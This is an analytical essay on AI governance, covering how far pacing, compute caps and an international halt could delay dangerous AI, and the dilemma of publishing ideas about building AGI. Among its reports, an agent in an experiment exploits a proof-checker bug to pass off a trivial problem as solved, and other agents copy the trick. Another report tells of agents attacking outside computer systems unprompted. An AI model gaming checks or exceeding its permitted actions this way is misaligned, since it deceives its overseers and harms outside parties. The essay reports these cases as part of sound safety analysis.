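Researchers can also assume that alignment succeeds and ask what happens next. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google DeepMind, do this in *From AGI to ASI* to study how AI might develop beyond AGI, though they stress that a solution to alignment is "by no means a given".

The assumption lets Genewein and colleagues concentrate on technology. To count as superintelligence by their standard, a system should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem. Developers might reach it by scaling up present methods, finding new ones, organising many AGI systems into groups, or having AI improve AI. A shortage of data could slow them down, as could the difficulty of testing a system that is better than its examiners. Genewein and colleagues think progress is unlikely to stop exactly at the human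 level. With low confidence, they expect it either to stall before AGI or to continue fairly smoothly into a weak form of superintelligence.

This makes AGI less useful as a deadline. If one upheaval follows another, governments will have to keep revising whatever they settle beforehand. Any rule that relies on only a few organisations being able to afford dangerous work would also fail within a decade if the computing cost of a task fell fourfold every year, even if the best models never improved. Genewein and colleagues calculate that at that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten.

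But assuming that alignment is solved leaves out some of what governments need to know. Genewein and colleagues point out that unsolved alignment could slow progress, because developers cannot make good use of systems they cannot control. The assumption also leaves open whose intentions the systems follow, and it would hold even if a superintelligence perfectly obeyed a single general. Their study does not cover most questions about how society should respond.

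Developers may not be able to finish alignment first and leave governance for later. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which Paglieri and colleagues had a group of AI agents prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it swap a hard problem for a trivial one, and others copied the trick. Several agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and then staged a boycott. They had no power to punish the agents that cheated or to call in the experimenters, who concluded that such powers could have contained the problem. If this holds more widely, keeping large groups of agents aligned will itself require institutions.

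### Rules for the wrong technology

Plans made this early may fit a technology that nobody builds. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which regulated home taping just before personal computers made most of the law obsolete. They think the American government's hands-off approach to the early internet has aged better. Bad rules also tend to last, because changing them is difficult and expensive.

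Amodei has seen the same thing happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, which the company can rewrite whenever it likes. When the company lists requirements for future models in advance, he says, 95 per cent of the effort is likely to go into requirements that turn out to matter very little, while some of the biggest risks are not on the list. He therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety practices but did not prescribe them.

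He now wants binding rules because he thinks the risks are clear enough to write rules for. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that showed how serious a threat AI could pose to computer security. Under his proposal, independent testers would check the most powerful models for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block a model that failed. He also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Waiting for good evidence made the rules easier to design, but it used up time governments needed to implement them.

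Winter and Bullock try to avoid this trade-off by asking governments to build the ability to regulate without yet choosing the rules. They recommend measures such as gathering information from developers, protecting whistleblowers, preparing to test models before release, and writing legal definitions that officials can update more quickly than a statute. Recruiting experts and setting up secure testing takes years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably be too late. Winter and Bullock would spend almost any amount on this preparation, even on measures with a 95 per cent chance of achieving nothing.

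The Off Switch follows similar logic, since people who disagree about whether to stop AI development can still agree that it should be possible. Winter and Bullock agree with Barnett and Scher on the need to prepare, but less on what to prepare for. Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier development and think it has no realistic chance in the near future.

Building capacity answers the objection well where the right rule depends on technical facts nobody has yet, as in safety testing. But it creates flexible powers over the AI industry, which would be as useful to a government trying to entrench itself as to a careful regulator. Amodei would limit the power to block models to his four kinds of risk and add protections against political favouritism.

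Regulatory capacity also cannot replace decisions that must be made before the opportunity disappears. Expert regulators cannot recreate a time when rival countries did not know which of them would win. The strongest case for settling rules before AGI is therefore for limits on the people who control AI, and many of these limits depend very little on how AI works. For example, a law requiring automated weapons to obey the courts would not become outdated as a law about tape recorders did.

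## Does preparation work unless capability research slows down?

Under parallel preparation, people do alignment research and pass laws limiting those who control AI while capability research continues. The preparation has to finish first, because such a law protects nobody if legislators pass it after one of the people it limits has taken over. Alignment research has a similar deadline. Whether the preparation finishes in time depends more on how fast safety work moves relative to capability research than on the speed of either alone.

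### What has to finish first

Suppose the remaining safety work would take six years at today's speed, and capability research would produce a dangerous system in four. Nobody knows the real figures, so these are only illustrative.

| Speed of safety work | Speed of capability research | Safety work would finish in | Dangerous system arrives in | Safety work done by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's | Today's | 6 years | 4 years | 67% |
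| Double | Double | 3 years | 2 years | 67% |
| Double | Triple | 3 years | 16 months | 44% |
| Double | Today's | 3 years | 4 years | All |
| Today's | Half | 6 years | 8 years | All |

Doubling both speeds doesn't help, because the dangerous system still arrives with a third of the safety work undone. To finish in time, safety work has to become at least 1.5 times as fast relative to capability research as it is today (six divided by four). People can speed up safety work, slow down capability research, or do some of each. So preparation can succeed without a slowdown, but only if safety work speeds up by enough more than capability research does. Automated alignment research might bring that about, though the same AI systems also speed up capability research.

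The benefit of a fixed-length delay is the safety work people do during it. If capability research and safety work continued at today's speeds, a two-year delay would be just long enough to finish the safety work. If AI had already doubled the speed of safety work, a one-year delay would do as much good as a two-year delay would today. Late delays therefore help more than early ones, except for serial research that AI cannot shorten. A halt that took away safety researchers' models or computing power would help less, because they would get less done during it.

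In the table, safety work is a single job with a finishing date, which is too simple. Security improvements help even if only half of them are made, but a system for verifying a treaty may be useless if it is left unfinished.

### Why Amodei now wants to slow down

Amodei (2026) makes a similar argument about the value of time in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks the pause proposed in 2023 made little sense because nobody had a good answer for how to use the extra time. Models then could not act coherently as agents and had little ability to deceive or hack, so slowing down to study their alignment seemed to him like trying to learn about human psychology from "experiments on bacteria". Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and he believes even an extra year or two before AI becomes critically capable could greatly reduce the danger.

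He has a point about experiments, since a pause in 2023 would also have postponed the models that researchers now learn from. His point is weaker for work that doesn't need capable models. Diplomats and engineers could have spent those years working out how countries might check one another's AI projects, and they would now have methods to propose.

Two developments changed Amodei's mind. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. Second, a large group of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems without being asked to. The attack did little economic damage, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers.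 He thinks every leading company should act as if the incident had happened to it, because milder ones had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

Many people at the companies already held a similar view before his essay appeared. According to IFP, an American think tank, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter in July 2026 asking the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. Pacing means limiting how fast capabilities advance, without stopping them, so that safety work can keep up.

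Amodei's plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they can check whether it keeps its promises and examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in the same way. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some of this coordination is legally difficult. Third, democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

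At the end of November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined American legislation based on five principles:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, test the models.
3. Outside evaluators work inside every leading company.
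4. A speed limit prevents AI from building its own successors without people understanding or intervening.
5. The country paces the frontier as a whole.

The speed limit would be a waiting period, initially of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future models' capabilities. It could still study the model or use it for safety research. Lifland reports that, on the fifth principle, Amodei favours blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees with him on both, but doubts his premise that careful management and moderate caution can make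 the risks small.

Anthropic began working with the outside evaluators and delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the large first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Smaller-scale research continues. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capability research. Only the pretraining delay and the 14-day wait bear directly on the race in the table. Pausing releases protects the public from misuse but does not by itself slow research inside the company.

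### How much time would this buy?

The AI Futures Project used a model of how AI could speed up its own development to estimate how long such delays would postpone two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers at AI research and so automates that research completely. The second is an AI that can automate nearly all white-collar work. A waiting period of 60 to 90 days would postpone the first milestone by about 2 months and the second by about 3.5 to 5 months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if it applied throughout the period of rapid acceleration, would postpone the first by about 2 weeks and the second by about 4 weeks. The six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days.

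These estimates are all medians, and Lifland stresses that the range of plausible results for the longer wait is wide. He thinks the figure for pretraining is slightly too low. The estimate for the longer wait also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's wording covers only models that are significantly more capable, so a company might avoid much of the wait by improving its models in small steps.

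A six-week delay to pretraining slows progress much less than a two-week waiting period. The pretraining delay happens once, and research continues during it. When training starts, the company has six more weeks of discoveries to put into the model, and the better model makes up most of the lost time. The waiting period recurs with every new model, and each time it keeps that model, the best available researcher, out of the research.

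The effect builds up with each new model. Suppose that each one makes research twice as fast as the previous one did. During a 60-day wait, people using the older model do only as much work as they could have done in 30 days with the new one, so they lose 30 days. After four such models, they have lost 120 days. With a 14-day wait, they would lose 7 days each time, or 28 days in total.

Gould and Bostock (2026) got similar totals in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, when they ran the AI Futures Project's model with superintelligence as the milestone. A 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. They also give the same reason why the delay isn't longer, which is that the older model is only slightly behind. The match with the arithmetic is partly luck, because the full model includes much more than a fixed doubling.

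Gould and Bostock point out that 126 days is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. Whether it is enough depends on how much safety work remains. In the earlier example, two years of work remain when the dangerous system arrives, and 126 days would be enough for about a sixth of it.

A stronger measure would limit the computing power that companies use for capability research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a cap of 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive progress by a year. In an example of such a shift, capability research falls from 64 to 19 per cent of a company's computing power, and other research, including safety research, rises from 4 to 11 per cent. The ratio of other research to capability research would then be about nine times as high. The cap would slow capability research while speeding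 up other research, but their relative speed would change by less than the ratio of computing power, since research also needs people and good ideas. Larsen and Dean think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use the time to negotiate something more durable.

Companies could combine compute caps with waiting periods. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (2026), Lifland and Dean tentatively judged that caps are about as good as waiting periods or slightly better. Caps slow research immediately, while the benefits of waiting periods last longer. They also consider a freeze that would bar everyone from using models above a chosen capability level for AI research.

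For any of these rules to work, someone has to check how companies use their chips. A company could announce a waiting period and still use the new model for research in a data centre that no auditor sees. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants companies to report how they divide their computing power and outside auditors to verify the reports. He considers audited reporting necessary for nearly every form of pacing less extreme than switching off the chips.

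### Limits on capability

Amodei's fifth principle would limit capability directly. A model that reached a certain capability threshold would be held back until its safety and security had improved to match, however long that took.

A fixed delay helps only if it is long enough to finish the safety work. A capability limit that nobody may pass without adequate safeguards more directly addresses the risk that parallel preparation finishes too late, because it would hold however long the safety work took. But it works only if people can measure capability and tell whether the safeguards are adequate.

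One possible measure of capability is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A score of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing evenly among ten words. Lower scores are better, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

A limit on perplexity alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results. That training could make a model much better at hacking or research without changing its score for predicting text.

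The limit would then encourage a method with its own alignment problems, because models that learn from rewards sometimes find ways to collect them without doing the task. Perplexity might still be useful as one measure among several.

Judging the safeguards may be harder than measuring the capability. Lifland thinks disputes over whether to block a model are unavoidable, because the science of risk assessment is too immature to settle them. He still wants the government to be able to block models, since he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own products. But for now he prefers limits on computing power, which would slow research without requiring proof that a particular model is dangerous.

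### The case for stopping first

If safety work needs many more years, a few months of delay will not change the outcome. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute therefore propose a halt that could last for decades. They believe that developers are not on track to solve alignment before somebody builds superintelligence. They add that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction, which many experts think is about right, would far exceed the risk that governments accept from the nuclear industry.

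Their agreement would start with a coalition led by the United States and China. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The upper limit is low enough that it would have ruled out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times as many operations. The agreement would also restrict research that could lead to superintelligence by a more efficient route, but people could keep using existing AI.

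Enforcement would depend on the chips, which are expensive, specialised and made by few companies. Governments would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, an Nvidia chip used to train AI, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations a second, so at half that speed, 16 would take about two years to reach the upper limit. A small laboratory could keep its equipment, but anyone who wanted to exceed the limit quickly would need many more chips, which would be easier to detect.

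Scher and colleagues argue that the halt has to be global. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the leading Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up.

The AI Futures Project reaches a related conclusion. Its Plan A, published as *AI 2040*, is an international effort to pace AI development as part of a broader set of policies. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then negotiate either Plan A or the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume research as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

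Plan A places international coordination before any serious regulation at home. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) later suggested that the reverse order might be better in practice. Chinese companies train some of their models on the output of American ones and may also steal models or methods. If American companies progressed more slowly, Chinese companies would have less to copy.

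### The case against a halt

Amodei has read the arguments for a halt but still calls a halt "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build it safely.

The worry about China is the most common objection, and it applies to slowing down as well as to stopping. In a separate account of how the competition might look in 2028, Anthropic argues that democracies have to lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules that govern it. The company considers computing power the most important ingredient and says the main task for democracies is not to squander the large lead they already have.

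*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) draws the opposite conclusion from that lead. It argues that the United States can safely slow down because its real advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the work, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers, and more AI workers in its economy and armed forces.

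Calculating the effect of a cap gives a rough check on this argument. If China has one unit of computing power and puts 64 per cent into capability research, it uses 0.64 units. The United States, with nine units and a 15 per cent cap, would use 1.35, about twice as much. But several American companies share those nine units. If three companies had equal shares, each would use only 0.45, less than a single Chinese project that pooled all of China's computing power. Parrack considers this objection, along with the danger that export controls on chips fail or that the United States loses its lead by accident. His argument therefore works best for a limited slowdown with strict export controls. It gives less support to a long halt, because China would have more time to build its own chips.

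Supporters of an international agreement reply that it would stop China too. Opponents doubt that China would sign, or that anyone would notice if it cheated. The US and Chinese governments have had a little contact. Amodei welcomed steps by the White House to set up a hotline with China for reporting incidents, and IFP recommends using the countries' talks on AI to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Both measures fall far short of letting each country inspect the other's data centres.

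Verification is a real weakness of the halt, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. The chip features that would let inspectors check remotely how people use a chip still need development, so inspectors would at first need continuous physical access, which could expose secrets. Better algorithms also let people do more with the same number of operations, so a limit that is safe today might be too high in a few years. Scher and colleagues reply that waiting makes all of this harder, because more chips will be in more places. The objection also applies to milder policies such as a waiting period, which would require someone to monitor what companies do with their chips. Anyone who thinks such monitoring is impossible has to reject most forms of pacing as well.

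Lost benefits are a stronger argument against a long halt than against a short delay. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. Most forms of pacing would leave current uses of AI alone or expand them. In Larsen and Dean's example, the share of computing power that serves customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. Pacing would harm people who would have benefited if more advanced systems had arrived sooner.

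A rough upper limit on that loss is everyone who dies during the delay, which is about 60 million people a year, or 0.7 per cent of the world's population. Even if advanced AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.7 percentage points. By the same measure, a halt of about 14 years would lose as many lives as a 10 per cent chance of extinction. AI would not prevent every death, and many people would also count future generations, so the real balance is more favourable to waiting. But justifying a halt of several decades requires either a high estimate of the danger or some concern for people not yet born, while a delay of a year or two is much easier to justify.

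Amodei and his critics disagree largely about how much safety work remains. If a year or two would be enough, as Amodei hopes, the United States might manage it without China. Lifland expects the work to take many years, and the American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is necessary.

### What the companies have promised the White House

On 29 September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a joint promise on safety. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the title does not refer to systems that far exceed people (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*).

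Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, reports that each company committed to internal controls that track what its models can do in sensitive areas such as biology, check the models' alignment and stop them from launching cyberattacks. A dedicated team should run those controls, and an outside auditor should verify that they work. An independent board committee should review the auditor's reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. Several of these practices already existed at the companies that signed.

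The agreement gave no dates. In December the companies accepted some, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| What each company should have done | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own safety monitoring team | End of December 2026 |
| Engaged an auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| Published a dated plan for its technical controls | End of December 2026 |
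| Adopted basic standards that the controls must meet | End of January 2027 |
| Convened its independent board committee (a goal only) | End of January 2027 |

The Accord is voluntary and sets no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. Trump called it "morally binding", but Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, found no announced means of enforcing it. The auditors could do some of the checking that pacing requires. Amodei sees the Accord as a move towards his own first step, though an auditor may not get the same access as an employee. None of the four commitments limits how fast the companies may improve their models, so a company could keep all four while putting most of its computing power into capability research.

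The signatories disagree with some of Trump's advisers about what should follow. Amodei called the agreement "a start", and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said much the same. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks treated it as an accomplishment in itself, although its text mentions possible future "laws or regulations". Trump has opposed federal legislation. Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, thinks they could pass a bill but might meet resistance from the White House.

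## Should a researcher publish an idea about how AGI could be built?

A contributor to LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers discuss their work, once thought that developers could build AGI within three to five years by combining existing AI techniques in the right way. While writing a post about the design, the contributor began to worry about publishing it. The contributor admitted that the design might not work, but if it did, publishing it would also give it to people who cared little about safety.

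The author proposed discussing the design quietly with people who work on AI safety. They could judge whether it was feasible and, if so, start working out how to align it. The author expected this to be much easier than aligning a system whose design nobody knew. One person who replied liked starting with a small private discussion. Another had chosen to say nothing, despite having specific views about what current AI lacks and which research would supply it. This person considered sharing those views "all downside", because it would bring AGI slightly closer if they were right and change little if they were wrong.

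That conclusion leaves out the benefit the author hoped for. If knowing the design would help people align AGI, a researcher has to weigh that benefit against the downside of publishing.

### What counts as an information hazard

The danger is usually called an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined this as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He set aside false information, though it can also do damage. By his definition, a mistaken theory of AGI is not an information hazard, though its author may be unable to tell that it is mistaken.

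Some hazards come from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, and others from a general idea. A well-prepared developer who knows only that nuclear fission could power a bomb might be able to work out the details. Drawing attention to public information can also do harm, because someone looking for a way to cause damage has countless options, and a warning about the most dangerous ones shortens the search. An essay on how to build AGI would mostly carry the last two kinds of risk, since it would contain arguments and no working system.

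Trying to hide an idea can draw attention to it. Bostrom gives the example of Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. A researcher who claims to know how to build AGI but refuses to say how may likewise attract more interest than one who says nothing.

### The case for silence

Steven Byrnes sometimes refuses to discuss how he thinks AGI will work, even with other alignment researchers. In *"Endgame safety" for AGI*, he says his opinions are all "either wrong or infohazards". When the other researcher protests that the answer would help with safety research, Byrnes thinks they should work on something else until an AI researcher publishes the answer.

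Byrnes defends this with a hypothetical fact, Secret Knowledge X, which is a key ingredient of AGI. Hearing X would let another researcher work out Alignment Idea Y. Byrnes would still keep X to himself, because somebody will publish it eventually and work on Y can start then. Alternatively, Google DeepMind might discover X and keep it secret. Its safety team could then work out Y, and the company could go more slowly because its competitors would not have X.

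How much harm this waiting does depends on whether X is the bottleneck for AGI. Suppose someone else will publish X in three years, and AGI will arrive four years after X becomes known. AGI then arrives in four years if Byrnes shares X today, and in seven if he stays silent. Researchers get four years to work on Y in both cases, but they get three extra years for everything else if he stays silent.

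Now suppose that AGI will arrive in seven years whether or not X is shared, because it also needs computing power that nobody has built yet. Sharing X today gives researchers seven years to work on Y, while keeping it secret gives them four. If Y takes five years, keeping X secret means that Y won't be finished when AGI arrives.

Byrnes has doubts about predicting the order of obstacles, so he can't easily rule out this second possibility. Y may also be the kind of serial research that suffers from a late start.

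Leake (2024), who co-founded the research organisation Orthogonal, makes the more sweeping case in *Please stop publishing ideas/insights/research about AI* that nearly any idea about AI could be dangerous to spread. Leake argues that building an aligned superintelligence is harder than building any superintelligence, and that far more people are trying to do the easier thing. Alignment researchers need to finish first, so before publishing they should ask, "does this help alignment more than capabilities?" In Leake's view, publishing an idea that fails this test does harm, even if the harm is small. This applies even to ideas that are already public, because publishing them again may bring them to more people's attention.

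Publishing an idea can speed up safety work more than capability research, even though more people work on capabilities. Suppose 100 people work on safety and 1,000 on capabilities, and an idea saves the first group 20 person-years of work and the second group 50. The capability researchers save more work in total, but the idea moves the safety field ahead by a fifth of a year and the capability field by only a twentieth. If what matters is which field finishes first, publishing this idea helps.

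Leake told critics that the post was partly meant to make people weigh the effects of publishing, because many publish by default. Leake also thought that research on which goals to give an AI was usually safer to publish than research on how to make an AI pursue them. In the post, Leake otherwise advises sharing ideas privately among trusted alignment researchers, but concedes that nobody has set up a good way to do this.

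### The case for publishing

One commenter on Leake's post drew the opposite conclusion from the imbalance in numbers. If capability researchers outnumber equally able safety researchers by more than ten to one, capability research would speed up by less than 10 per cent even if all the safety researchers switched to it. But if safety researchers stopped publishing, safety work might slow down by half. On those figures, stopping would be worth the loss only if publication were doubling the speed of capability research.

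The halving is a guess, and another commenter replied that safety research sometimes helps capabilities disproportionately to its size. The calculation also covers the whole field's publications, so it is less useful for judging one unusual idea, since a few ideas may matter far more than all the others combined.

Secrecy also makes the field's debates harder to follow. A contributor to the Alignment Forum, a site closely connected to LessWrong, suggested that researchers talk past one another about how hard alignment is and when AGI will arrive because both questions depend on detailed ideas about how AGI might work. Researchers with better ideas are less likely to describe them.

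A commenter there thought that most researchers worry too much. There are many capability researchers, and some are extremely clever, so an alignment researcher is unlikely to have found a key idea that all of them have missed and will keep missing for long. The commenter believed that people usually make the same discovery within a few months of one another. Anyone who has had an idea for more than six months, and has searched the literature without finding it, should suspect that it doesn't work.

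That rule of thumb assumes that good ideas get published, but AI companies keep a lot of their research secret. An idea missing from published papers may be wrong, or a company may already be using it. If a company is already using it, publishing the idea could help that company's rivals catch up.

Even a correct idea is of limited use until somebody has evidence for it. Researchers see far too many proposals to try them all, and several commenters on Leake's post argued that the valuable part is knowing which ones work. *ArchSpace* (2026) proposes a standard test for new language-model designs, which illustrates the effort involved. Researchers first compare the new design with an ordinary one at five levels of computing power. They then train models with a billion parameters on about 160 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, to see whether the improvement lasts. If an essay has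 no results, its readers have to do all of this testing themselves. A famous researcher who presents the same idea at a major conference, with code that anyone can run, gives other researchers much more reason to act on it.

AI systems can now propose and sift ideas themselves. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) instructs an AI system to match research findings to a design's weaknesses and combine several findings into something new. *EvoTreeNAD* (2026) has an "Idea Agent" that suggests several designs at once, some cautious and others more exploratory. Such systems make it more likely that somebody will find a given idea even if a researcher doesn't publish it. But they also make it less safe to assume that nobody will notice an obscure post, since an AI system can read far more posts than a person can.

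Silence can also protect bad ideas from criticism. One commenter on Leake's post pointed out that people far from the frontier tend to overestimate how new their insights are, partly because so much work is secret. If they are too frightened to investigate an insight, they may keep overrating it. If they show it to others, they might learn that it fails and be able to stop worrying about it.

Good alignment work may be impossible to separate from dangerous ideas. The essay *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that anyone who learns how to build an aligned AGI must also learn something about how to build AGI. If so, researchers who avoid every subject with implications for capabilities will also avoid the subjects most likely to produce progress on alignment. The people building the most powerful systems also cannot use alignment research they never see. And a researcher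 who stays silent can slow AI down only a little, since most of the field will carry on.

Byrnes agreed in a reply to the essay that these drawbacks were real, but he wanted researchers to decide case by case. The essay argued that most people would do more good if they stopped considering whether their work might bring AGI sooner. Byrnes answered that some actions bring AGI much closer for almost no safety benefit, and that anyone who refused to consider timing would never notice them. He publishes some ideas and withholds others, finds the decisions stressful, and says he will never know whether he made the right ones.

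### Weighing a single idea

A simple calculation can show what such a decision depends on, even if nobody knows the right numbers. Imagine a researcher called Mira who has thought of an ingredient for AGI that she calls Marigold. The name stands for no real technique. The expected value of publishing it is:

value of publishing = (s × B) − (r × m × c)

Here r is the chance that Marigold is right, m is how many months sooner AGI would arrive if Marigold is right and is published, and c is the harm from each lost month. s is the chance that publishing helps safety, and B is how much it would help. Mira can measure both B and c as percentage-point changes in the chance that AGI turns out well.

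She has to compare publishing with what would happen if she didn't. If someone else will publish Marigold next month, publishing now can bring AGI forward by at most about a month and give safety researchers only a month's head start.

In one situation, Mira has good reason to think that several companies are already testing Marigold and will keep their results secret. Publishing would tell those companies very little, but it would inform safety researchers elsewhere, who would otherwise hear nothing about Marigold. In the other situation, nobody else seems to be pursuing Marigold, and Mira has experimental results suggesting that it works. The numbers below are invented.

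| | Companies are already testing it | Nobody else is pursuing it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Marigold is right (r) | 10% | 40% |
| Months by which AGI comes sooner (m) | 0.5 | 6 |
| Cost of a lost month (c) | 0.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Expected cost | 0.01 points | 0.48 points |
| Chance of a safety benefit (s) | 5% | 20% |
| Size of the benefit (B) | 0.6 points | 0.6 points |
| Expected benefit | 0.03 points | 0.12 points |
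| Value of publishing | +0.02 points | −0.36 points |

Mira should publish in the first situation and stay silent in the second because of how many months publishing would bring AGI forward in each. In both situations, the chance of a safety benefit is half the chance that Marigold is right, because a wrong idea about AGI is unlikely to help anyone align one. Both sides of the calculation therefore rise and fall with r. Publishing is worthwhile if it would bring AGI forward by less than 1.5 months (0.5 × 0.6 ÷ 0.2), whether Marigold has a 1 per cent or a 90 per cent chance of being right.

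If an idea is unlikely to be right, the decision whether to publish it matters less, but publishing isn't necessarily the better choice. This weakens the argument that publishing is safe because most ideas are wrong. Wrong ideas can also have effects. A critic might learn something by refuting Marigold, or safety researchers might waste a year preparing for a system that nobody can build.

The answer also depends on how much harm a lost month does. If it were 0.02 points instead of 0.2, the expected harm in the second situation would fall to 0.048 points, and Mira should publish there too. Someone who expects the remaining safety work to be quick, or who thinks earlier AGI would save many lives, might choose a figure that low or lower, while someone who shares Soares's view that alignment needs decades of sequential research would choose a higher one.

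Mira is not well placed to estimate these numbers herself. She may want to publish because she is proud of the idea, and then persuade herself that publishing is good for safety. Fear can also bias her against publishing. *I Would Have Solved Alignment, But I Was Worried* argues that frightened people treat uncertain harms as likely and uncertain benefits as doubtful, and that they feel more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to do.

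### When several people have the same idea

Errors of judgement become more dangerous when several people can publish the same idea. Suppose ten researchers have each thought of Marigold independently, and publishing it would do harm. They all want the best outcome for everyone, but each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would help. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35 per cent, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of them publishes Marigold.

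Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, named this problem the unilateralist's curse. If N people each make the mistake with probability p, and their errors are independent, then:

chance that someone publishes = 1 − (1 − p)^N

The researcher who is most optimistic about publishing decides for everybody. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Researchers can run into this problem even if none of them is selfish and they have no general bias in favour of publishing.

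One of their historical examples is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each had decided to keep the mechanism secret. Staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, then worked it out and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries acquire the bomb, but thought nuclear secrecy did more harm by keeping policy in the hands of a small elite. Bostrom and colleagues leave open whether the magazine was wrong, but the secret came out because one group judged differently from everyone else who could have revealed it.

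They recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by just enough to cancel the group's bias. One way to apply it is to vote. If Mira's ten researchers voted and their errors were independent, a majority would wrongly support publication in only about one in 7,000 cases. But she may not know who the others are, and asking around would spread the idea.

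Each person can also set a higher standard for acting without consulting anyone. In one version of the model, the true value of an action varies as much from case to case as people's errors in estimating it. If two people can each take the action, each should do so only if they estimate its value to be at least 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to 1 standard deviation. Mira could do the equivalent by asking whether she would still want to publish if she learned that everyone else with the idea had decided against it.

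The curse is in tension with the argument that someone else will publish the idea anyway, since both start from the possibility that many people have it. If nine others each have a 10 per cent chance of publishing, Marigold has a 39 per cent chance of staying secret if Mira stays silent, so her silence has some value. With 40 others, the chance falls to about 1.5 per cent, and her silence achieves very little unless most of them hold back too.

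Giving everyone a veto creates the reverse problem. Suppose ten co-authors have an idea that would do good, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If all ten must agree before they publish, they will suppress it 65 per cent of the time.

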